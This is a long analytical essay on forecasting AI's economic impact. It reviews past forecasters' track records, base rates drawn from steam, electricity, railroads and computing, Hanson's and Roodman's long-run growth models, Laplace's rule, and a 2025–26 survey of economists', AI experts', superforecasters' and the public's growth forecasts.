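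In the ten years after Frey and Osborne published their forecast, the United States added nearly 20 million jobs, and unemployment fell from about 7% to under 4%. That contradicts the newspapers' version of the forecast, but it is only weak evidence against the original, because a job can be technically automatable and still exist. Changes in individual occupations are more informative. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable and accountants a 94% chance. The number of telemarketers has since fallen by more than half, while the number of accountants has grown by about a fifth.

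Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs has held up less well than their total. They gave writers and software developers only about a 4% chance of being automatable, because they treated originality as one of the main barriers to automation. Within ten years, language models were speeding up writing and programming more than almost any other work, while lorry drivers, rated at 79%, were still driving. The estimate was meant to judge technical capability, and it misjudged it for jobs that now matter a great deal.

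Another criticism is that the 47% estimate treated everyone in an occupation alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD using data on the tasks that individual workers said they did. They found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk, because most people in "high-risk" occupations also do some work that is hard to automate.

### Why effects are harder to predict than inventions

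Three separate collections show a gap in accuracy between forecasts of technology and forecasts of its effects or of the economy. The last row of this table combines the records of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein on their non-fiction predictions, as reported in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

| Collection | Technology | Effects, or the economy |
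|---|---|---|
| Wise, 1890–1940 | More accurate | Significantly less accurate |
| Mullins | 37% right | 18% right |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 51% right | 35% right |

Mullins's economic forecasts are mostly about output and employment in general, so they are weaker evidence on this point than the other two rows.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gave the best-known explanation in his 1990s essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. He argued that uncertainty remains even after an invention works. A new technology usually starts out crude, and people judge it by the one problem it was built to solve. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where cables couldn't be laid, mainly to and from ships, and did not foresee broadcasting. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, one of the most promising uses anyone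 suggested was a better hearing aid.

The value of an invention also depends on inventions that don't yet exist. Rosenberg's best example is the laser. Bell Labs' lawyers were at first reluctant to patent it because they could not see what light had to do with telephones. Their doubt was reasonable, since nobody could then send light far through a glass fibre without losing most of it. Once engineers solved that problem in the 1970s, lasers and fibre together transformed long-distance communication. Forecasting the laser's effect in 1960 would have required forecasting the fibre too. The electric motor's value similarly depended on redesigned factories.

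Buyers find uses that the inventors never considered. According to Quartz, early forecasters expected the telephone to be used mainly to broadcast music and lectures to subscribers, and did not foresee that people would want to talk to each other. Engineers can use physics to work out whether a device is possible, but not to predict what millions of customers will do with it.

Rosenberg's account is a reason to think forecasts that add up the tasks AI can do are too low. If AI follows the pattern of radio and the laser, its most valuable uses may not be on any list of existing tasks. Acemoglu's inputs, for example, come from experiments with writing and customer service, which were the obvious uses of a chatbot in 2023.

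Rosenberg's examples support high forecasts less than they seem to, because he chose technologies that succeeded. It would be just as easy to write an essay about inventions that had fewer uses than people hoped. Kahn and Wiener, for example, expected nuclear explosives to dig mines and generate power. Supersonic airliners worked but never became an ordinary way to travel. Unforeseen uses increase a technology's effect and missing complements reduce it, so together they widen the range of plausible effects more than they raise the central estimate.

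### Is the record good enough?

Published success rates for past forecasts vary enough to support very different conclusions. *Flawed Forecasts*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that only about 20% of the forecasts reviewed in marketing professor Steven Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes* proved accurate. *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes a review that found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* at least partly right. Isaac Asimov scored 44% in the collection that Karnofsky describes, but zero in a comparison of experts and psychics published by the Center for Inquiry (1997), an American sceptics' organisation. The scores depend on which predictions the researchers included and how strictly they marked them.

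When a forecast is vague, its grade depends more on how strict the judge is. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't define "reliable". Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A generous judge could mark that one right because a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but a strict judge would require a machine that could reason about more than chess. Hardly any of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and few expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to be careful.

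Muehlhauser's conclusion that we can learn little from the historical record about whether long-range forecasting works seems too pessimistic. Vague forecasts add noise to a success rate, but they don't explain why forecasts of effects did worse in every collection that counted them separately, or why Kahn and Wiener did so much better on computers than on everything else.

Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is more optimistic. He chose the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not because their predictions had come true. The research group Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Clarke got 47% right and Heinlein 32%. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people believed at the time. On the harder ones,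 Asimov was right on 10 of 21, Clarke on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine", since these were casual guesses by novelists about the distant future. He expects today's forecasts of AI to do better, because people have put thousands of hours into them.

Karnofsky had a stake in this result, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a hopeless record for futurists would undermine that argument. His reasoning is fair for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but less so for forecasts of growth. Even Asimov and Clarke did noticeably worse on growth, and more effort may not close the gap. Leontief and Duchin put far more work into their projection than any novelist did, and still went wrong because they assumed that people would keep buying the same things.

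The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a closer match for today's AI forecasters, since he extended trends in computing. According to Karnofsky, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true. Dan Luu, a programmer who has reviewed many futurists' records, found that people who explained everything with one big idea generally did poorly, even when the idea was correct. One such idea was that economic growth will soon create almost infinite wealth. He also noticed that poor forecasters advertise a few correct predictions and never study their wrong ones.

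Karnofsky distinguishes forecasters who are often wrong from forecasters who are overconfident. Kahn and Wiener were right about 45% of their bold predictions 30 years ahead, which is respectable, but they mistakenly called all of them very likely. In 1967 they could already see that computing had a steady trend behind it and hibernation did not. If they had given about 80% to the computing forecasts and well under 50% to the rest, their list would have been one of the best long-range forecasts ever made.

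## Why past transformations give a weak base rate

Kahn and Wiener would have been less sure of their list if they had first asked how often earlier predictions of new inventions came true. That frequency is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The set of cases a forecaster chooses is the reference class. People on all sides of the argument about AI and growth use base rates. Economists who expect growth of about 2% cite 150 years of American history, and some people who take 30% growth seriously cite 12,000 years of world history.

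### Why forecasters start from base rates

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement. The members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a member who was an expert on school curricula how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished its textbook in eight years.

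The team's first guess was an inside view, based on the details of its own project, while the expert took an outside view, based on the record of other projects. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that adding the outside view makes forecasts more accurate. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applies their advice to the whole world economy.

The expert's answer was useful because he knew of many similar teams. Transformations of the whole economy are very rare, and they differ greatly from each other. The years since 1870 contain only ten complete fifteen-year periods, and the United States had no lasting peacetime run of double-digit growth in any of them. If the chance of such a run were 1% in each period, the probability of seeing none in ten periods would be 90%. If the chance were 10%, that probability would still be 35%. The record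 therefore favours 1% over 10% by less than three to one, although a government would plan very differently for those two numbers.

### What earlier general-purpose technologies added

The obvious reference class for AI is general-purpose technologies. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate the contributions of steam and electricity, and Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh used the same method for computers.

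| Technology | Period | Contribution to labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.4 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.4 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 1.0 |
| Information technology, US | 1995–2000 | 1.6 |
| Information technology, US | 2000–2006 | Just under 1 |

The forecast for 2026 to 2041 depends on which row of the table matches AI's current stage. AI will add almost nothing to growth by 2041 if it is where steam was in 1800, but about 1.5 percentage points a year for a while if it is where computers were in 1995. Each technology in the table had a higher peak contribution than the one before it. Extending this pattern would put AI's peak above two points a year, but three cases are too few to support a trend.

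These figures are shares of the growth that took place, so forecasters should not simply add them to a baseline. Information technology contributed about 1.6 percentage points to American productivity growth in the late 1990s, but growth rose by only 1.2 points, partly because it had already been contributing about 0.7 points before 1995. If AI contributes a point a year while the contribution of older technologies fades, total growth may hardly change.

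Estimates of the gain from each technology also depend on the method. Aghion and Bunel compared growth before and during each wave and found a bigger gain from electricity than from digital technology, but growth accounting gives the opposite ranking. Some of the difference comes from the choice of countries, since Aghion and Bunel measured electricity's gain in Europe.

### The dispute over railroads

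More than a century after the railroads were built, economists still disagree about how much they contributed to the American economy. In 1964 Robert Fogel estimated that moving the freight of 1890 by canal, river and wagon instead would have added costs equal to less than 5% of national output. The economy was growing by about 4% a year at the time, so by this measure the railroads had added little more than a year's growth.

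Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016, using detailed maps of the transport network to measure how much railroads had improved each county's access to buyers and how this affected the value of its farmland. They estimated that national output would have been about 3% lower without railroads, close to Fogel's figure for farm goods. But Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later studied manufacturing and estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railroads.

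Most of the difference comes from an assumption about how well the economy used its labour and materials. Suppose a factory could make goods worth $130 from an extra $100 of labour and materials, but has too few customers within reach. When a railroad arrives and the factory expands, the country gains the extra $30 as well as the saving on freight. Fogel's method counts only the saving on freight, because it assumes that labour and materials were already going where they were worth most. Acemoglu's forecast for AI makes the same assumption through Hulten's theorem, so it leaves out the same kind of gain, and nobody knows how large that gain would be for AI.

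Estimates of how much railroads added to economic growth differ sixfold, even though the technology's whole history is known. Fogel's estimate is 0.1 percentage points of growth a year when spread over fifty years of railroad building, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's is nearly 0.6.

### Steady growth since 1870

A forecaster can look at total growth instead of measuring each technology. Conversable Economist (2026) plots the 150 years of roughly 2% growth in American income per person that Charles Jones cites, with a dip in the Depression and a rebound around the Second World War. If that trend continues, income per person will be about 35% higher in 2041, whatever happens in AI.

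In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), Tyler Cowen puzzles over the same record. He notes that people in 1920 lived in a completely different world from those of 1870, with electricity, consumer goods and fast travel, yet the growth figures for the years between look mediocre. Cowen says he would "side with the reality, not with the numbers". But a GDP forecast has to predict the numbers, and daily life can change almost completely over fifty years without unusual growth in measured GDP.

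American income per person can't always have grown at 2% a year. It was about $2,400 in 1870, in 1990 prices, and people need roughly $400 a year to survive. Had income grown at 2% before then, Americans would have been below that minimum as recently as the 1770s. The economist Lant Pritchett used this argument to show that growth must have been far slower for most of history. So the 150-year record covers only the period after a great acceleration, which a longer record would include.

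### Farming, industry and a possible next step

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* divides history into three phases. Growth was extremely slow before farming, somewhat faster after it, and by far the fastest in the roughly two centuries since the Industrial Revolution. People disagree about whether growth sped up gradually or jumped between phases, and the two views lead to different forecasts.

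The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models history as a series of jumps between growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. In the version Hanson prefers, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once the industrial mode has fully taken over. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next one follows the pattern, output would double about every two weeks.

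To estimate when the next growth mode might start, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes did. Versions of this calculation give ten possible dates, of which three had already passed when Hanson wrote, one is 2032, and six run from 2066 to 2162. So the growth modes mostly imply that no new mode will start by 2041, but that the change will be enormous if one does start.

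Hanson tested the method using only data up to 1900. A simpler, four-mode version of the model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of the industrial mode around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the timing is less reliable than the growth rates, but a fifteen-year forecast depends mainly on timing.

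The growth rates have not held up well either. Hanson expected the world economy to be moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. Output was doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote, but it took nineteen years to double after 2000. In another version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

### A curve through 12,000 years

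David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, took the other reading, in which growth speeds up continuously. Roodman starts from an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the size of output affects its growth rate. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant. Using estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. If *B* is positive, output doubles faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date.

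In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They probably chose the day as a joke. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation because plagues and wars can delay growth by centuries. He hoped this would make the explosion merely possible, but the model makes it practically certain, with a median date of 2047. According to his less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the fitted curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level.

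Roodman's curve implies that world output in 2026 should be about 70% higher than in 2019, but the actual rise is a little over 20%. The curve overshoots because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. In the equation, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(*B* × the current growth rate). An explosion in 2047 therefore requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the true figure. Restarting the equation in 2026 with growth of 3% moves the explosion to about 2087 and gives growth of only 4% in 2041.

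Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and checking whether the next figure was surprising. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulated histories. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicts. This suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break and that growth has since stopped accelerating. Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration to falling birth rates, which broke the feedback loop between output, people and ideas. The model assumes that the loop still works, so it can't predict when AI workers might restore it.

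The early data are poor. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Roodman uses, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For most of history, Roodman's output series is largely population multiplied by a bare subsistence income, so growth under farming mostly meant more people rather than higher incomes. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman conceded that with data this bad, advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate. Roodman reads the result as a sign that growth is unstable over long periods and could rise or collapse, which is a reasonable conclusion but a much weaker one than a forecast for 2047.

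### A jump of three points or a jump of ten times

People who accept that growth accelerated in the past still disagree about how to measure the acceleration. Davidson notes that world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year.

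Benjamin Jones objects that the ratio of modern to ancient growth depends on an ancient rate that nobody knows. If that rate was 0.03%, the ratio is a hundred, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In either case, growth rose by about three percentage points. A second rise of that size would take world growth to about 6%, well short of double digits.

Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to argue that 3% growth was impossible, because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 points. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted while output doubled several times, which rules out the tiny or zero rates that make the ratio meaningless. His example shows that past rises don't set an upper limit on future ones, but it is one case and gives no reason to expect the next ratio to be ten instead of two.

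The speed of the last acceleration in growth may be more useful to forecasters than its size. Economic historians estimate that growth in Britain, the first country to industrialize, rose from under 1% a year in the mid-eighteenth century to about 2.5% a century later. That is an increase of about a quarter of a percentage point every fifteen years.

The table compares what these readings of the past imply if each one applies from 2026 onwards.

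| Reading of the past | Growth to 2041 | Output in 2041, as a multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth since 1870 | 2% a year (US, per person) | 1.35 |
| A general-purpose technology that adds a full point | 3% a year (US, per person) | 1.56 |
| Roodman's curve, restarted from 3% growth | Rises from 3% to 4% (world) | 1.7 |
| Another rise of three points | 6% a year (world) | 2.4 |
| Roodman's curve, as fitted | Rises from under 9% to about 30% (world) | About 10 |
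| Another tenfold rise | 30% a year (world) | 51 |

The reference class decides the forecast, and history doesn't say which one to use.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The rule adds two imaginary observations to the real ones, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. The estimate is the fraction of all these observations in which the event happened.

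The United States has had no sustained peacetime run of double-digit growth in the 156 years since 1870. With the two imaginary years there is one success in 158, so the chance that a run begins next year is 1/158, or about 0.6%. If next year is blank, the chance for the following year falls to 1/159, and so on. The chance of fifteen more blank years is

157/158 × 158/159 × … × 171/172 = 157/172 = 0.913

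So the chance of at least one run beginning within fifteen years is 8.7%, or about 9%.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 1950, which many people regard as the start of the modern economy, gives 15/92, or about 16%. Counting from 2000 gives 36%, because the imaginary success has more weight when the record is shorter.

A much longer record gives a much smaller chance. If farming and industry are the only two transformations in 12,000 years, adding one success and one failure to the record makes three successes in 12,002 years, or a chance of 0.4% over fifteen years. But this treats a year in 8000 BCE as equal to a year in 2026, when far more people are inventing things. In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy about when AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work, Davidson instead weighted each year by its economic growth or technological progress. He found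 that all the years from 5000 BCE to 1956 count for only about 140 to 220 modern ones. He estimated that if two transformative changes have happened and the chance of another is proportional to technological progress, the chance is now about 1 in 130 a year. Over fifteen years that is 11%, compared with 0.4% when every year counts equally.

Laplace's rule also starts with too high a probability, giving any event a 50% chance on the first trial, before there are any observations. Someone using it in 1870 would have given a 94% chance of a double-digit run by 1885. Davidson found the same fault when he applied the rule to AI, where it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of reaching human-level AI within ten years. In replies to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he notes that the early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, because the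 rule gives the first trial 50% whether it lasts a day or thirty years.

He solves this by choosing the first-year chance from experience of similar projects. For human-level AI, he prefers a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Applying those values to double-digit growth gives the following chances for the next fifteen years.

| Chance given to the first year | Counting from 1870 | Counting from 1950 |
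|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The start date hardly matters when the first-year chance is low, because years without the event are expected and barely change the estimate. The answer then depends mostly on the first column, a judgement about how hard the event is. Laplace's rule gave Davidson a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036, but his own central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were, so even in 2021 these numbers were only a starting point.

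Laplace's rule gives a stranger result if we allow that the event may be impossible. Suppose someone in 1870 gave a 20% chance that sustained double-digit growth can't happen in a rich country and otherwise followed Laplace. After 156 years without such growth, the probability that it is impossible would rise to about 97%, and the chance of it happening in the next fifteen years would be 0.2%. If the person had started with a 1 in 100 chance of such growth in the first year, rather than Laplace's 1 in 2, the figures would be 39% and 3.4%. Laplace's rule makes the event so likely early on that its long absence leads the person to almost rule it out. Davidson found the same pattern for AI.

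### What counts as double-digit growth

The claim that the United States has never had sustained peacetime double-digit growth would be false without the words "sustained" and "peacetime". Real GDP grew by 10.8% in 1934, 8.9% in 1935 and 12.9% in 1936, and by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943. Official annual data start in 1929. Estimates for earlier decades also include some single years above 10%, though economic historians dispute those estimates.

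The table applies Laplace's rule to the 96 yearly growth rates from 1930 to 2025 under four definitions.

| What counts as the event | Times it happened | Chance in the next fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Any year with growth of 10% or more | 5 | 59% |
| Any episode, however many years it lasted | 2 | 35% |
| An episode that took output far above its previous peak | 1 | 25% |
| An episode far above the previous peak, in peacetime | 0 | 13% |

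There are good reasons to exclude the fast growth of the mid-1930s and early 1940s. Output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so the growth of the next three years only restored it to its earlier level. In the 1940s much of the extra output was ships, aircraft and ammunition, which did not raise living standards, and the government rationed food and petrol. But people chose these exclusions after they knew what had happened, and every exclusion lowers the base rate. The bet between MacAskill's and Moll's sides avoids part of this problem because it sets the definition in advance. It measures growth from the previous peak, which would have excluded the 1930s, but growth at the pace of 1942 would meet its 15% threshold.

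Both episodes of fast growth began when many Americans were out of work. About a quarter of workers had no job in 1933, and unemployment was still near 15% in 1940. Firms could expand very quickly because labour was available, and growth slowed once nearly everyone was working. This fits the argument that labour normally limits growth and that AI workers could remove the limit. The support is weak, though, because factories and machines were also idle then, while AI workers would need new ones.

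The base rate changes again if the reference class includes other countries. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu cites the double-digit growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and China as evidence that such rates are possible. Those countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which the richest countries can't do. Their record shows that a society can build, retrain and reorganise fast enough to grow 10% a year, but not whether new technology could arrive that quickly.

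### Is AI outside every reference class?

People who trust base rates argue that most stories about why a new technology is different have turned out to be wrong. The record of long-range forecasts, especially of economic effects, supports this argument. Cowen's 2022 post responded to the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian, who thought US growth could rise to 20% or more within ten years. Four of those years have passed, and growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was far below that.

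Clancy also argues in the Asterisk debate that automation is not new, since machines have already taken over unloading ships, assembling products and doing calculations. In principle the country could have built as many of these machines as it liked, and the workers they replaced did move to other jobs, yet growth stayed near 2%. The reward for automating the remaining work also rose throughout the century, as wages went up and firms spent more on research, but growth did not speed up. A model that predicts faster growth from AI should be able to explain why the same forces had so little effect before.

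Besiroglu argues that earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and engineers had to redesign the work around every one. An AI system that could do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once, and firms could make more of it by buying more computing power.

Something can also happen even if it has never happened before. Before August 1945 no single bomb had destroyed a city, and counting past bombs would not have helped anyone forecast that one would. Davidson's default view, which he calls the "ignorance story", is that growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons economists do not fully understand, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

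Economists also lack a good explanation for why growth has been so steady. Roodman shows that standard models produce constant growth only if economists assume it, usually by having technology improve at a fixed rate. Davidson finds that most attempts to derive it need one number in the model to have an exact value, and that growth explodes or dies out if the value is slightly different. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that a growing population supplied more and more researchers as ideas became harder to find. American population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so on this account economic growth will slow in the coming decades unless something else makes up for the slower growth in researchers, and a forecast of 2% growth in 2041 needs to be justified too.

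The argument that AI has no precedent is correct about a machine that can do nearly all work, including physical work. It is much weaker for AI systems that do part of most office jobs, because looms, tractors and computers also took over large parts of the work of their time. Every new technology is unique in some respect, so someone who drops the base rate whenever a technology looks special will always drop it. A fair test is whether a theory that also explains the past predicts that the special feature would change growth. In most growth models, replacing all human labour passes that test, but automating half of it does not clearly pass.

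### What a careful forecaster can take from history

Past technologies are most useful for forecasting how much AI will add to growth if AI remains one technology among others. Three general-purpose technologies, measured in different ways, added between a few tenths of a point and about a point and a half a year at their height. A forecast like Acemoglu's, of less than a tenth of a point a year over fifteen years, implies that AI will be weaker than those technologies or still in its early decades. A forecast of three extra points a year implies that AI will be about twice as strong as information technology was at its peak, and the information technology boom lasted less than ten years.

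The most defensible calculations put the probability of sustained double-digit growth over the next fifteen years between about 1% and 16%. That range is too wide for a forecast, but it rules out some positions. The 156 years of data can't justify the certainty of a 0.01% estimate, and a 60% estimate needs strong evidence about AI itself, because the economic record doesn't support a probability nearly that high.

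A forecaster can combine the base rate with growth models by estimating the chance that AI will replace labour in general. The base rate applies if it does not, and growth models are a better guide if it does. Davidson took this approach, giving more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2100 and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause growth of 30% a year. He therefore put the chance of such growth this century above 10%.

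With invented numbers for 2041, suppose the chance that machines can do nearly all work by the mid-2030s is 20%, the chance of double-digit growth in that case is 30%, and the chance otherwise is 1%. The total is

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.068, or about 7%

Tripling the base rate from 1% to 3% raises the total only to 8.4%, while doubling the chance that such machines arrive in time raises it to 12.6%.

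## How forecasts by economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public differ

The probabilities in that calculation were invented, but researchers have asked people for their own estimates. The most thorough survey of AI's economic effects, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. All four groups gave nearly the same forecast of economic growth to 2030. They differed more about how fast the economy would grow if AI became extremely capable.

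### How the survey worked

About half of the AI experts worked at companies that build or apply leading AI models, and the others studied AI policy at think tanks. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. Prizes went to the best written explanations. No payment depended on the accuracy of the main forecasts, which nobody can check before 2030.

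Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all freelance jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
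| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people do | Help in any home or factory in the world |

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. All three scenarios assume some progress, so anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose the slow one. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much firms use it, and the instructions told respondents to allow for regulation and other delays. Respondents then forecast growth, employment and other measures, without assuming any scenario and under each one.

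### What the groups expect

The table gives each group's median answers. Growth is the average yearly rate over the five years shown.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rapid scenario | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth, 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
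| Growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, above the median of 10%, because a minority thought it much more likely. Today's figure for comparison with the last row is about 62% of adults. Economists attribute more than half of the fall, or about ten million people, to AI.

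The economists forecast growth of 2.5%, about half a point more than their profession usually forecasts, though they didn't attribute all of the difference to AI. Karger and colleagues compared this with nine other official and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House's budget office was higher, at 2.8%.

The survey has no question about 2041. Karger and colleagues fill in the years between the two periods with a straight line. On that assumption, the economists' unconditional forecast implies a US economy about 1.45 times as large in 2041 as in 2026. For the rapid scenario, the economists' forecast implies a ratio of 1.64 and the AI experts' forecast a ratio of 1.86.

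No group's median forecast comes close to double-digit growth, but some individuals' forecasts do. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% a year in the late 2040s. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 5%, and a quarter of the economists at least 4.5%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for that scenario into one distribution, growth had a 10% chance of exceeding 8.4%. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, so their forecasts imply a less than 1.5% chance of both rapid AI progress by 2030 and growth that fast.

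Karger and colleagues also analysed the written explanations. Economists most often said that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, and cited electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. People with growth forecasts in the top fifth expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles. A few doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure, since it isn't clear whether output from space would count as American.

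### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and 147 (3%) completed it. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 121. Only 1% to 2% of the AI company staff they invited took part, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters.

The economists who answered were younger, more often European and less widely published than the invited group as a whole. Only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented career stages and continents, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. But weighting can't correct for people's reasons for taking part. An economist willing to spend eight hours thinking about AI may expect more from it than one who ignores the invitation, or may have taken part for the $800.

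Economists' growth forecasts were similar in a second sample, which is somewhat reassuring. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the main survey, gave a shorter version to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI every month. The panel's 54 economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, twice the main survey's figure. Their median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was still 2.5%. In the rapid scenario it was 3.0%, a little below the main survey's 3.3%. Computer scientists, whom the main survey left out, forecast higher growth, at 3.0% unconditionally and 5.0% in the rapid scenario.

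Two groups of economists made similar growth forecasts despite disagreeing about AI progress. The panel has the same weakness as the main survey because its members also agreed to spend a lot of time forecasting AI.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Karger and colleagues measured how much of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth from 2025 to 2029 comes from each kind of disagreement. They used the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a combined forecast can be split into parts that add up to the total.

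| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from individual uncertainty rather than disagreement, since each economist gave a wide range and those ranges overlap. Disagreement about what AI would do to the economy is about fifty times larger than disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In growth rates, the typical difference is 0.6 percentage points for the first and less than 0.1 for the second. The result was similar in all four groups, including the AI experts, and the researchers concluded that Tom Cunningham was wrong to say that people disagree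 mainly about AI itself.

The method can also attribute more of the variance to disagreement about AI progress than to disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues give an example with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Here, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about its effects for 3%.

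Unlike the real economists, both imaginary forecasters think rapid progress would change growth enormously. If a scenario would add only about one percentage point to growth, average growth is nearly the same whether the scenario's probability is 14% or 23% (the median among AI experts on the monthly panel). The table shows average growth in the late 2040s under both probabilities, assuming 2.4% growth if AI progress is not rapid.

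| Growth if AI progress is rapid | 14% chance of rapid progress | 23% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (economists' median) | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 5.3% (AI experts' median) | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 6.3% | 8.7% |

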